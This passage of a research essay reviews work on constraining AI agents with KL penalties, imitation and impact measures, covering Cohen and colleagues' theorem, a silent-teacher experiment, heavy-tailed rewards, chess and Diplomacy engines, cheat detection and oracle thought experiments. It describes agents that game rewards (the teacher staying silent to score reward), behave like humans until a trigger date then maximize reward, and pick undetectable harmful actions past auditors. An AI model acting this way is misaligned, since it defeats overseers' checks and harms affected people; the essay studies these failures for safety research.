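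The proof pairs each program that predicts an office worker's behaviour with a variant that makes exactly the same predictions until 1 January 2030, and from then on predicts that the worker will do whatever gets approvals fastest. The variant needs extra code to recognise the date, define the goal and find the best plan. If this code takes 100 bits, the variant's starting weight is 2^−100 of the original's. That ratio stays fixed until 2030, because the two programs make identical predictions and so their weights rise or fall together. On 1 January, the imitator therefore still gives a probability of at least 2^−100 to the worker turning into a ruthless maximizer of approvals. An agent that behaves this way from then on diverges from the imitator by at most 100 bits (69 nats) in total, however many actions it takes.

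The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, but an agent that can find the best policy within its budget will choose one that scores at least as well. Cohen and colleagues worry about cases in which near-maximal reward requires something terrible, such as taking control of the mechanism that delivers the reward. In those cases, an agent could imitate people and use none of its budget until something simple and new happened, then use all of it.

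In the email accident, the assistant causes harm through truly ordinary acts. This agent instead exploits the model's inability to rule out extraordinary ones. An agent could do either within the same budget.

In any familiar programming language, even a crude planner takes hundreds of bits to write, so the theorem has little bearing on a lifetime budget of 20 nats, or about 29 bits. It matters more for budgets that look small per token. If an assistant writes a million tokens and diverges by 0.001 nats on each, the total is 1,000 nats, or more than 1,400 bits.

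More examples of human behaviour help very slowly, because the theorem's bound depends on them mainly through K(E). As data accumulates, simple events stop being new, so the next new event takes longer to describe. But each moment is a new event, which a program can pick out by its number. After a billion steps, that number takes about 30 bits, and doubling the data adds only one more. An agent willing to wait can find an even simpler new event, since some later moment will have an unusually short description. "Step 10^100", for example, is easier to specify than most ten-digit numbers. By Proposition 2 in the paper, the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. But the wait might be far longer than the agent's life, so the logarithmic figure is more practical. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving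 cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues do not reject KL divergence as a measure of distance. Total variation distance, another common measure, is worse because it counts only how much probability has moved and ignores how unlikely the new behaviour was. Under a limit of 1 per cent, an agent could act like the human 99 per cent of the time and otherwise follow the highest-scoring plan, even if no human would ever carry it out. Cohen and colleagues prove that under this kind of limit, only optimal actions become more probable, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the human. A finite KL budget at least prevents the agent from taking actions to which the base policy gives zero probability.

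### The teacher who stopped talking

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available base model, played the student and also supplied the teacher's base policy. After each student reply, a small separate network rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

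The usual fixed penalty was hard to tune. A weak penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a high-scoring strategy, while a strong one kept it from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a set budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with budgets of 20 nats and four with budgets of 10, then discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

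The teacher learned to say nothing rather than to flatter the student. A blank turn from the teacher tended to produce a blank turn from the student, which the rating network scored as neutral, at 0.5. Since the teacher collected a reward for every reply, many blank exchanges earned more total reward than a few cheerful ones. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. The 10-nat agents had too small a budget to make that change or guarantee that the student would stay silent, but they used nearly all of it to move towards the same behaviour.

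Most of the divergence from the base model came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several blank turns, the base model itself predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The agent in the theorem also diverges mainly when it switches to a simple pattern, and continuing the pattern adds little. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without increasing the budget, the proportion of blank turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, although the divergence per token had halved.

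The researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. It rated the 10-nat teacher better than the base model in 15.3 per cent of comparisons, and the 20-nat teacher better than the base model in 11.3 per cent. The 20-nat teacher lost to the 10-nat teacher 82.3 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's conversation more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher's in 96 per cent of comparisons.

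A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the base model, as Proposition 1 allows. They did not count such conversations, so this is a guess about the training data, though a plausible one.

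The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent found and exploited silence, a simple strategy that the base model had not ruled out. But the theorem also relies on reward-maximizing behaviour being simple because a short program can define it as whatever maximizes reward. The teacher's silence was simple because blank turns are easy to repeat. The experiment also did not involve an unprecedented event or a catastrophe. According to the 2024 paper, systems at the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

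### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to change the base policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that acts only when all its credible models of the human agree that the human might act that way. It works as follows:

1. It ranks its models of the human by how much weight they have after the evidence so far.
2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
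3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives.
4. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the human to choose.

Suppose three models predict that a worker will reply to an email with probabilities of 70, 60 and 90 per cent, and forward it with probabilities of 30, 40 and 10 per cent. The imitator replies 60 per cent of the time, forwards the email 10 per cent of the time, and asks for help the other 30 per cent.

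This removes the loophole in the theorem. On 1 January 2030, one program still predicts that the worker will become a ruthless maximizer, but the original program does not. If both are on the list, the imitator uses the lower of their probabilities, so it assigns zero probability to any extraordinary action that the original program rules out.

If α is smaller than δ times the starting weight of the true model of the human, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model never drops off the list. As long as it stays on, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. Any agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so a budget measured against the imitator also holds against the human. Cohen and colleagues describe the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

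The main burden on the designers is keeping a human available. The 2021 paper proves that the cubed probability of asking for help, summed over all steps, has a finite expected total. The imitator must therefore ask less and less often, but the decline can be slow. If the probability fell as t^−0.4, for example, the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps and would never stop asking. In a toy example, an imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the agent it was imitating. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Most steps involved no request from a client, and it asked for help on about 4 per cent of the steps that required a choice.

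A human is much harder to model than the travel agent. Designers do not know how much starting weight the true model has, and a cautious guess means a smaller α, a longer list of models that must agree, and more requests for help. The exact method also takes far too much computation. Using several separately trained networks in place of the list might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. They had no experimental results for the remedy and knew of no leading language model trained this way.

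Even a perfect version would not prevent the email accident. The worker sends one email in 1,024 at the fatal second, and every credible model assigns that probability, so the penalty for choosing this second is still only 6.9 nats.

Readers of the paper objected that the approach fails once someone wants an AI to do what a person could not. People can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when no human would have tried the steps that led there, so it may be possible to extend rewards to new situations further than examples of behaviour. Another reader doubted that imitation was fundamentally more limited, because a reward learned from past cases also has to be extrapolated. The authors largely concede the loss of performance and claim only that their approach offers a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

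A participant in the LessWrong discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suspected that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans. A model might write long, beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is that it should cheat. The silent teacher example supports this suspicion, since each blank turn was a likely continuation of the ones before. One suggested fix is to apply the penalty at several scales, such as to a summary of the conversation as well as its tokens. A conversation with a silent teacher would have a strange summary, but nobody has yet tested whether a base model would give that summary a low probability.

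### Rare and extreme errors in the reward

A KL penalty can also fail when the base policy is perfect, if the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The paper proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, an agent can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, while achieving no more true value than the base policy does.

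Suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t³, so an error above 1,000 has a base probability of one in a billion. An agent that raises this to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to its average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.15 nats. If it aims for errors above a million instead, it needs only one in 100,000 tries to gain the same 10 points, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. Each larger error adds more divergence because it is rarer, but the agent needs so few of them that the total falls. Light-tailed errors, such as those of a normal distribution, become rare too quickly for this to work. If such errors are also unrelated to true value, Kwa and colleagues show that relaxing the penalty eventually produces as much true value as one could want.

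The researchers examined two openly available reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for token strings with exceptionally high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the model of human behaviour by 13.35 nats and gain only two or three hundredths of a point. The theorem therefore does not seem to apply to those reward models, although the researchers could not search every string. Other rewards may be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are. Capping a trading agent's reward to avoid the problem would leave the agent indifferent to enormous losses.

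One response is to use a distance that charges more for large likelihood ratios. The *Rényi divergence* of order α (a different α from the imitator's) is

D_α = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ P_AI(a) × [P_AI(a) / P_base(a)]^(α − 1).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, which is the quantity a quantilizer caps. The forum post *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* uses Rényi divergences to connect the two methods. At order 2, the two gambles in the example above have divergences of 11.5 and 18.4 nats instead of 0.15 and 0.0003, so aiming for rarer errors no longer reduces the divergence.

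In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a Rényi budget limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. They also trained a small language model on a reward they had made heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off. The result was similar when the language model could search for meaningless strings that fooled the reward model.

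These experiments probably make the Rényi penalty look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues gave every penalty the same weight, and since Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, the higher orders also restrained the model more strongly. Changing the measure also doesn't help when the agent makes an event certain. The divergence is then ln(1/p) at every order, so it is still 6.9 nats for the fatal second.

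A stricter measure can also block useful work. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles but not in the way a human does. Its imitation of a human solver will rarely produce a correct grid, so a quantilizer based on that imitation will usually fail too, unless q is very small. A KL penalty lets the AI solve the puzzle but gives little assurance that it does so as a human would.

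### Small changes that add up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, question both what the penalty should compare and how it should measure distance. In one of their simulations, a controller gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, and its proxy reward put too much weight on saving money. The controller learned to give slightly less insulin than the base policy would. Each dose was close to normal, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

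They instead compare how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action (its *occupancy measure*). They also replace KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*, the AI's average likelihood ratio minus one. Subtracting a multiple of the square root of this divergence from the proxy reward gives a provable lower limit on true performance if the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the base policy. That limit may still be below the base policy's true performance.

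In the insulin task, the base policy had a true reward of about −72,600. Training without a penalty lowered this to −599,000, and training with the best KL penalty on actions gave −73,400, no improvement on the base policy. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy raised the reward to −47,600, close to the −43,400 of a controller trained on the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing occupancy, and chi-squared divergence did only slightly better than KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between action and occupancy penalties to matter more as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

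Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) extend this method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by training the agent against the worst reward function that still has a given correlation with the proxy. In five simulated environments, their agents did better than Laidlaw's in the worst case. Other researchers have tried to fix the reward itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, and reports that a language model trained on it without a KL penalty did not exploit it.

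Chi-squared divergence penalizes certainty much more heavily than KL divergence does. An assistant that always picks the fatal second has a chi-squared divergence of 1,023, whose square root is 32. For a one-in-a-million event, the square root is about 1,000, while the KL divergence is only 13.8 nats. But an occupancy penalty, like Kosoy's method, can count only what its description of a situation includes. If the description omits the cyclist, the penalty will miss an assistant that picks a different fatal second each day. A KL constraint that compares the two policies after each full history, as in Cohen and colleagues' definition, would add 6.9 nats for every accident.

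## Human-like moves chosen by a stronger player

Board games let researchers measure how much an agent gains by choosing well among ordinary actions. A model trained on millions of recorded games to predict people's moves can serve as a base policy, and the results of new games show how much better choices help. A chess player has more than 30 legal moves per turn on average (*Modeling the Centaur*, 2024). Yet Maia, a family of neural networks that predict people's moves, is right over half the time.

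A model can predict good players' moves without playing as well as they do. One Maia model learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 on Lichess, a free chess site, but *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) puts its strength hundreds of points lower. (On this scale, called Elo, a player rated 100 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 64 per cent, with a draw counting as half a win.) The model reproduces the moves that tend to occur to good players, but it doesn't do the calculation that leads those players to reject some of them.

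### Search with a penalty

Jacob and colleagues added the calculation and kept the human model as a restraint. The model gives each move a probability τ(a). A search then tries out continuations and estimates each move's value Q(a), the result it can be expected to lead to. The agent picks its own probabilities π(a) to maximize

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ).

This is the penalty from language-model training, with the result of the game in place of the reward model's score. For fixed values of Q, the solution is

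π(a) = τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose people would play three moves with probabilities of 60, 35 and 5 per cent, and the search gives them expected scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. With λ = 0.05, the probability of the third move rises from 5 to 28 per cent. With λ = 0.02 it rises to 89 per cent.

For chess and Go, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

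Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1),

where N is the number of times the search has tried any move there and n(a) the number of times it has tried this one. The second term directs the search to moves people would consider, and it shrinks as the search returns to the same move. Earlier work had shown that this rule approximately solves a problem of the same kind, with the two distributions in the KL divergence swapped. A larger c keeps the agent closer to the human model, as a larger λ does.

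### Results in chess and Go

The search explored only 50 lines per move, yet it easily beat the human model it started from and usually predicted people's moves slightly better.

| Weight on the human model (c) | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: score against the model alone | Go: human moves predicted | Go: score against the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
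| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Search improves prediction, probably because people look ahead too. This fits with the finding that search helped more when players had more time. For players rated in the 1900s, it improved prediction by about 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and 2.2 in the slowest games. The agent became less human-like than the model alone only at the lowest setting of c.

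Two players can match human moves equally often even when one of them wins nine games in ten, because the effect of selection adds up over many moves. With one bit of selection per move, the agent could play a 40-move sequence that the base policy would produce about once in a trillion games.

The measure of human likeness is also lenient. It counts how often the agent's most probable move matches the person's, and it treats all misses the same, whether the agent's move was a natural alternative or one no person would consider. Jacob and colleagues also checked how much probability the agent gave to the person's move, and search improved this too. Neither test directly measures how often the agent makes moves that people never make.

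### Newer human-like engines

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that learned chess only from human games. It predicts a person's move, how long the person would think, and who will win, and it searches more in positions where a person would think longer. The researchers tested several versions, along with Maia, in 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people.

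Against opponents rated around 2500, roughly grandmaster level, Allie performed at 2136 without search and at 2528 with it. By the Elo formula, that 392-point lead gives an expected score of about 90 per cent against the weaker version. Yet search raised the share of human moves Allie predicted, across all levels of player, only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent. Spreading the same amount of search evenly over the game produced a rating of just 2318, so about half the improvement in rating came from choosing where to search.

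The best predictor of human moves does not use search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model, Maia-3, correctly predicts 57.1 per cent of the moves in the test set used for Allie. But Maia-3 has trouble predicting the moves of the very best players, and *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) shows that a chess engine can help. A version of Maia-3 proposes the 16 moves a person is most likely to make, the engine Stockfish scores them, and a small network learns how people's choices relate to those scores.

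The move played was among the 16 in 99.9 per cent of decisions by players rated 2500 to 2800, and in 99.7 per cent by players above 3000. For the players above 3000, the complete system, which also adjusts for each player's style, raised the share of correct predictions from 61.1 to 68.4 per cent. In a smaller paired experiment, nearly all of the improvement disappeared when Carlson left out the engine's scores. In Go, search helped predict the moves of professionals but not those of strong amateurs. It helped even for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before the players could have learned from Go programs.

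The best human players already choose among human-like moves by calculating, and how ordinary a strong move is depends on whose moves make up the base distribution. A designer who wants a more capable base policy could use records of exceptional people, but those records may not be purely human. In Carlson's raw data from Lichess, between 76 and 98 per cent of the decisions at ratings above 3000 came from engine accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. Carlson could remove these accounts because Lichess labels them.

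### Diplomacy, where players need allies

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A player can seldom win without help from others, but in the no-press version players cannot talk and have to infer one another's intentions from their moves. In these studies, the seven players' scores add up to 100 per cent, so the average is about 14.3 per cent.

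Jacob and colleagues adapted their penalty to this game. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored higher than search with no penalty and also predicted human orders better. The score probably rose because the calculation applies the penalty to all seven players, so it models the other six as behaving somewhat like people.

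An agent called DORA learned without human data, by playing itself, and became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. But *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a tournament with people, DORA came 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games, with an average score of 13 per cent.

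The agent Diplodocus combined self-play with a penalty for departing from human-like play. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, two versions of it came first and third, with average scores of 27 and 26 per cent. The players knew that each game included one AI but not which player it was. Each average had a standard error of about 4 points, and the best-placed human averaged 25 per cent, so the results put Diplodocus at expert level without showing that it was better than the best people. Three experts judged the games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

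Diplodocus was less restrained than the name of its method, "human-regularized", might suggest. While planning, it assumed that players followed the human model to varying degrees, with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1. After the first turn, it chose its own orders with λ = 0.0001. In the formula above, that value lets an advantage of a thousandth in expected score multiply an action's relative probability by about 22,000. The human model shaped its training and its forecasts of other players, but barely constrained its final choice. An agent can therefore use a good model of human behaviour to exploit what people will do without having to behave much like them itself.

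Cicero, also from 2022, extended this line of work to the full game, in which players negotiate in private messages. It combined a language model with a planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) points out that it depended on extensive human data and special-purpose components. According to Meta, which built it, Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people, sent an average of 130 messages per game, and scored more than twice its opponents' average. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. Gizmodo reported that the researchers saw no messages suggesting that players thought it was an AI.

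Cicero beat people mainly through strategy, rather than by talking them into bad moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports two dozen further games in which it consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion.

### The value of one or two moves

An agent may not need to choose every move. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two weakened copies of Stockfish, both rated 1500, play each other while a full-strength copy chose a limited number of White's moves. Each average in the paper comes from a million games.

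With no help, White scored 0.515 per game. One strong move at a random time made no useful difference, and five at random times raised the score only to 0.585. One strong move at a well-chosen time raised it to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822. The helper chose when to step in by comparing the estimated benefit of doing so immediately with the expected benefit of waiting. It measured benefit by the effect on the final result after the weak player resumed making its own moves.

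Keren also tried a version that played out two games, one in which the helper stepped in at the first suitable moment and one in which it waited for the next, and kept the better result. This raised the average for one move from 0.705 to 0.743. Most of the benefit had therefore come from recognising an important position, and knowing how the two games would end added less.

These figures are probably too high for people, who waste good positions more often than engines do. Keren compared people and engines using Lichess games and estimated that one well-chosen move would bring a human player to about 0.63. The helper also played the strongest move it could find, whether or not a person would have considered it. The experiment measures the value of timing, and limiting the helper to human-like moves would reduce that value by an unknown amount.

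### What statistics can detect

Cheating investigators face the problem of a safety auditor who must decide from a record of legal moves whether a stronger player chose some of them. The standard detection system, designed by Kenneth Regan and used by the international chess federation, estimates for each position the probability r that a player of a given strength would find the engine's first choice. It then computes

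z = (actual matches − Σ r) / √(Σ r(1 − r)),

and a z of around 4 raises a flag. If r is one half in every position, a player who matches the engine 55 per cent of the time has a z of 2 after 400 positions and 4 after 1,600. A slight excess of good moves means little in one game but becomes strong evidence over many.

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, object that such a total doesn't show which positions the good moves came in. Honest players tend to do worse as positions become harder, so a player whose accuracy rises just after a position becomes difficult deserves suspicion even if the total looks normal. Turk and Polson tested for this pattern in simulated matches of up to 60 games. Their test detected the most blatant assistance in 98 per cent of matches, after a median of 14 games, and moderate assistance in 46 per cent. It almost never detected the subtlest assistance,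 and it flagged none of 400 honest matches. But the simulated cheats showed the same pattern the test looks for, so these rates may not carry over to real players.

The email assistant that acted at a different fatal second each day also had normal totals, and an auditor would have to know which seconds were fatal to expose it. A chess investigator can get the equivalent knowledge by running an engine as strong as the cheater's on every position, but an auditor without a predictor as good as the AI's could not run a comparable check.

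### Where the analogy stops

Chess has fixed rules, so an engine can work out exactly which position follows from any sequence of moves. It can also play out the same position many times. Keren's averages are based on millions of games, and Allie learned from 91 million. An AI sending emails or managing a company has no exact simulator of the people involved and can't replay a decision to see what else might have happened. In this respect, game results overstate what an agent could achieve through ordinary actions elsewhere.

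Chess also gives both players full information. A stronger player wins by calculating better from facts anyone can see, and a spectator with an engine can check the calculation. Diplomacy hides only the other players' current orders and intentions. In the email example, by contrast, the danger came from a fact that nobody could have worked out from the email itself.

Games are harder than much of life because they have an opponent. A chess player looks for a reply to every threat, and a strong one will often find it, whereas the driver in the email example isn't trying to defeat the assistant's plan. An agent might need less skill to harm people who don't know they are in a contest. Even a perfect player can't beat a competent opponent from a lost position, but nobody knows how often everyday situations limit an agent as much.

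## A harmless answer that causes a hurricane

Researchers call an AI that can act only by answering questions an *oracle*. An oracle that may only answer yes or no has far fewer options than a chess player, but a thought experiment on the forum LessWrong casts doubt on whether even a one-word answer is harmless. It appears in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, which asked readers for help defining an AI that changes the world very little.

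Armstrong imagined an AI whose only action is to write the program for a second AI. The program travels down a wire where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The first AI predicts what will happen to the world if the program gets through and if it is erased, and it is penalized for the difference. If its goal were to make a thousand paperclips, the penalty would give it a reason to design a modest paperclip machine instead of one that takes over the world's factories.

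Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answered with a story. Someone asks an oracle whether a computer program halts, and the oracle answers YES. Reading the word makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. Because the oracle has to keep the world as it would otherwise have been, it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida with the closest thing to a hurricane it can produce.

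In this story the answer does good by accident, and the penalty causes the harm. But an oracle with other goals could use the same foresight to choose its answer in the first place:

1. Any answer, however innocuous, eventually has large effects, because the weather and much else magnify small differences.
2. A good enough predictor knows the effects of each answer it could give.
3. By choosing an answer, it therefore also chooses a future.
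4. A person who inspects the answers finds nothing wrong with any of them, so inspection doesn't limit which future it chooses.

The second step is the most doubtful. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had helped Armstrong with the post, argued that tiny disturbances such as the shuffling of electrons in a computer would have no effect that an AI could predict. Yudkowsky and a commenter called wedrifid thought this missed the point.

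### Would noise drown out the sneeze?

One reader asked whether the randomness of quantum mechanics would swamp such effects. Another replied that butterfly effects in classical physics should carry over to quantum physics. Christiano then gave a simple model in which a hurricane forms if an odd number of a million small events occur. The sneeze is one of those events, so it always reverses the outcome. But if at least one of the others is a fair coin toss, the probability of a hurricane is one half with or without the sneeze.

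Wedrifid objected that this probability describes only somebody's ignorance. In the actual world of the story, the sneeze prevents the hurricane, and an agent that knew enough about the other events could tell. The disagreement is really about how much "enough" is. If a predictor misjudges each of the n other events with probability ε, independently, it predicts the outcome correctly with probability

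1/2 + (1 − 2ε)^n / 2.

With a million events and an error rate of 1 per cent, the predictor's advantage over a coin toss is a decimal with more than 8,000 zeros after the point. At an error rate of one in 10,000, the advantage is still far too small to use. At one in a million, the predictor is right 57 per cent of the time, and at one in ten million, 91 per cent. An AI could therefore be vastly better than people at prediction and still have no control over the hurricane, but a further improvement could give it control rather suddenly.

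Whether any predictor could improve that much depends on the noise. In classical physics, thermal noise, the jostling of molecules, is random only to someone who doesn't know where the molecules are, so a better predictor might anticipate some of it. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nobody can know the result of a quantum event beforehand. If one such event has an even chance of reversing the outcome, more intelligence won't help. But quantum disturbances start small and need time to grow, so an agent could aim for an effect that arrives before they become large. The next section discusses whether the weather allows this.

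An agent can also look for effects that don't depend on chaos. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of pinball. Neither a human nor an AI can predict the ball's path after a few bounces, but an AI could still beat a human by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board.

In Wedrifid's example, someone has built the computer program so that its halting would prove a theorem. The theorem is the missing piece in an applied physics problem, and the solution would lead to a new technology for producing energy. An oracle that understands this knows that answering YES will change the world, and that refusing to answer might change it even more by revealing how important the answer is. Yudkowsky suggested a smaller case, in which the answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner. These are better examples than the hurricane of what a strong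 predictor might do with one word, because neither effect requires the oracle to follow individual molecules and noise wouldn't cancel either one.

### Whose predictions should count?

Another reply is that an effect nobody can predict does not change expected outcomes. This is correct only if the oracle can't predict the effect either. If it has no idea whether YES or NO leads to a hurricane, its choice does not change the probability of a hurricane, whatever its goal. But in the email example, the AI knew which second was fatal, although the worker did not.

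A limit on impact that counts only predictable differences must therefore specify whose predictions it uses. Armstrong's post uses the AI's own, and the order of the calculation matters. Suppose a hurricane will hit one of 100 coastal towns, and switching on the AI will almost certainly change which one, though the AI can't tell how. Armstrong has the AI estimate each town's risk with the AI on and with it off, then subtract. Both estimates are 1 per cent for every town, so the penalty is zero. If the AI instead estimated the size of the difference directly, it would expect one town to be hit and another spared, and the penalty would be nearly as large as possible even though the AI hadn't chosen which town was hit.

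Using the AI's predictions also makes the limit stricter as the AI improves. The AI can exploit an effect only if it can predict it, and the penalty applies to any effect it can predict. A limit based on human predictions would instead assign the same tiny penalty to every second at which the AI could send the email, so the AI could choose the fatal second without a larger penalty.

The drawback is that an AI with superb foresight foresees large effects from everything it does. Yudkowsky expected it to make an enormous effort to cancel them and return the world to its original course, perhaps using vast numbers of tiny machines. Christiano replied that the AI could always do nothing. If its goal is worth at most 1 point and doing nothing carries almost no penalty, it will never accept a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designer then needs only a measure that reliably assigns a penalty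 above 1 to seizing control of the world.

Yudkowsky doubted that "doing nothing" was safe. A computer that does nothing still gives off radiation and lights up its display at some particular moment. If the definition of inaction leaves those details open, the AI could adjust them to serve its other goals. The worry about ordinary actions therefore applies to this smaller set of actions too.

Christiano eventually described a much narrower arrangement. The AI works for 30 minutes in an insulated box, and then everything inside is destroyed except a small register containing the answer. People read the answer only after a full hour, and the penalty covers only what happens outside the box during that hour. Yudkowsky asked whether this did more than limit the AI's output and blow up the rest of the computer. Christiano answered that it was just a formal way of telling the AI to stay in its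 box. He was very sceptical that anyone could stop the AI from choosing a malicious answer, and by the end of the exchange neither of them was defending the safety of the answer itself.

### What impact measures would penalize

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, developed the proposal further. Their AI maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u is its goal, R is its impact and μ sets the price of impact. To calculate R, the designer lists millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates the probability of each possible combination of values if it is on and if it is off, and R is the largest difference between the two. Nobody has to measure these facts. The list is there to make it hard for the AI to gain great power without predictably disturbing some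 of them.

Armstrong and Levinstein give an example, similar to the sneeze, of an impact that should *not* count. On the day of a very close election, an AI serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, who then votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They consider this low impact because any number of trivial things could have swung the election. They want to count only changes that are predictable beforehand, and they point out that an AI's difficulty in predicting chaotic events helps to separate accidents from deliberate effects. But if an AI can predict the voter, serving apricots is a high-impact choice under the same rule, provided the election result is on the list.

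Daniel Filan's *test cases for impact regularisation methods* includes this breakfast and questions the verdict. Even if chance could have decided one close election, an AI that decided many close outcomes would have an undesirably large influence. In Filan's variant, only the AI can cook a "mega-breakfast", and the voter's choice depends on whether it does. Filan's instinct is that the AI should cook a normal breakfast there, which suggests that it should also leave the election alone when the decisive breakfast is ordinary.

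Armstrong and Levinstein's measure could also make an oracle useless, because a coherent message is strong evidence that the AI is on, and people may react to it. They therefore suggest exempting the message by having the AI compare a world where it sent a particular message with one where a random device happened to produce the same message. Since the person would sneeze in both worlds, the oracle no longer has any reason to destroy Florida. But it can now choose its message for any effect without a penalty, and Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message remains dangerous.

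A more promising variant exempts a result instead. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, a random device would otherwise pick one, and the owners later announce whether they have grown rich. The AI must then keep the world similar to one in which the random pick made them rich. If 20 of the stocks would make them rich, and buying one of those 20 would also start a war, then a random pick that makes them rich leads to war one time in 20. An AI that always chose that stock would raise the probability to 1, for an impact of 0.95 if wars are on the list. Armstrong and Levinstein call such an AI a "probability pump", because it only raises the probability of a result that people might have reached anyway. The oracle needs to be free to choose a good answer, but not to choose among good answers for some other purpose, and this variant comes closest to allowing that.

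Setting μ is as awkward as choosing q for a quantilizer. A designer could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that after a million uneventful reductions, the next small one might take the AI straight from inaction to something dangerous.

Attainable utility preservation takes a different approach. Alex Turner and colleagues introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer gives the AI some auxiliary goals, and it pays a penalty for changing how well it *could* achieve each of them:

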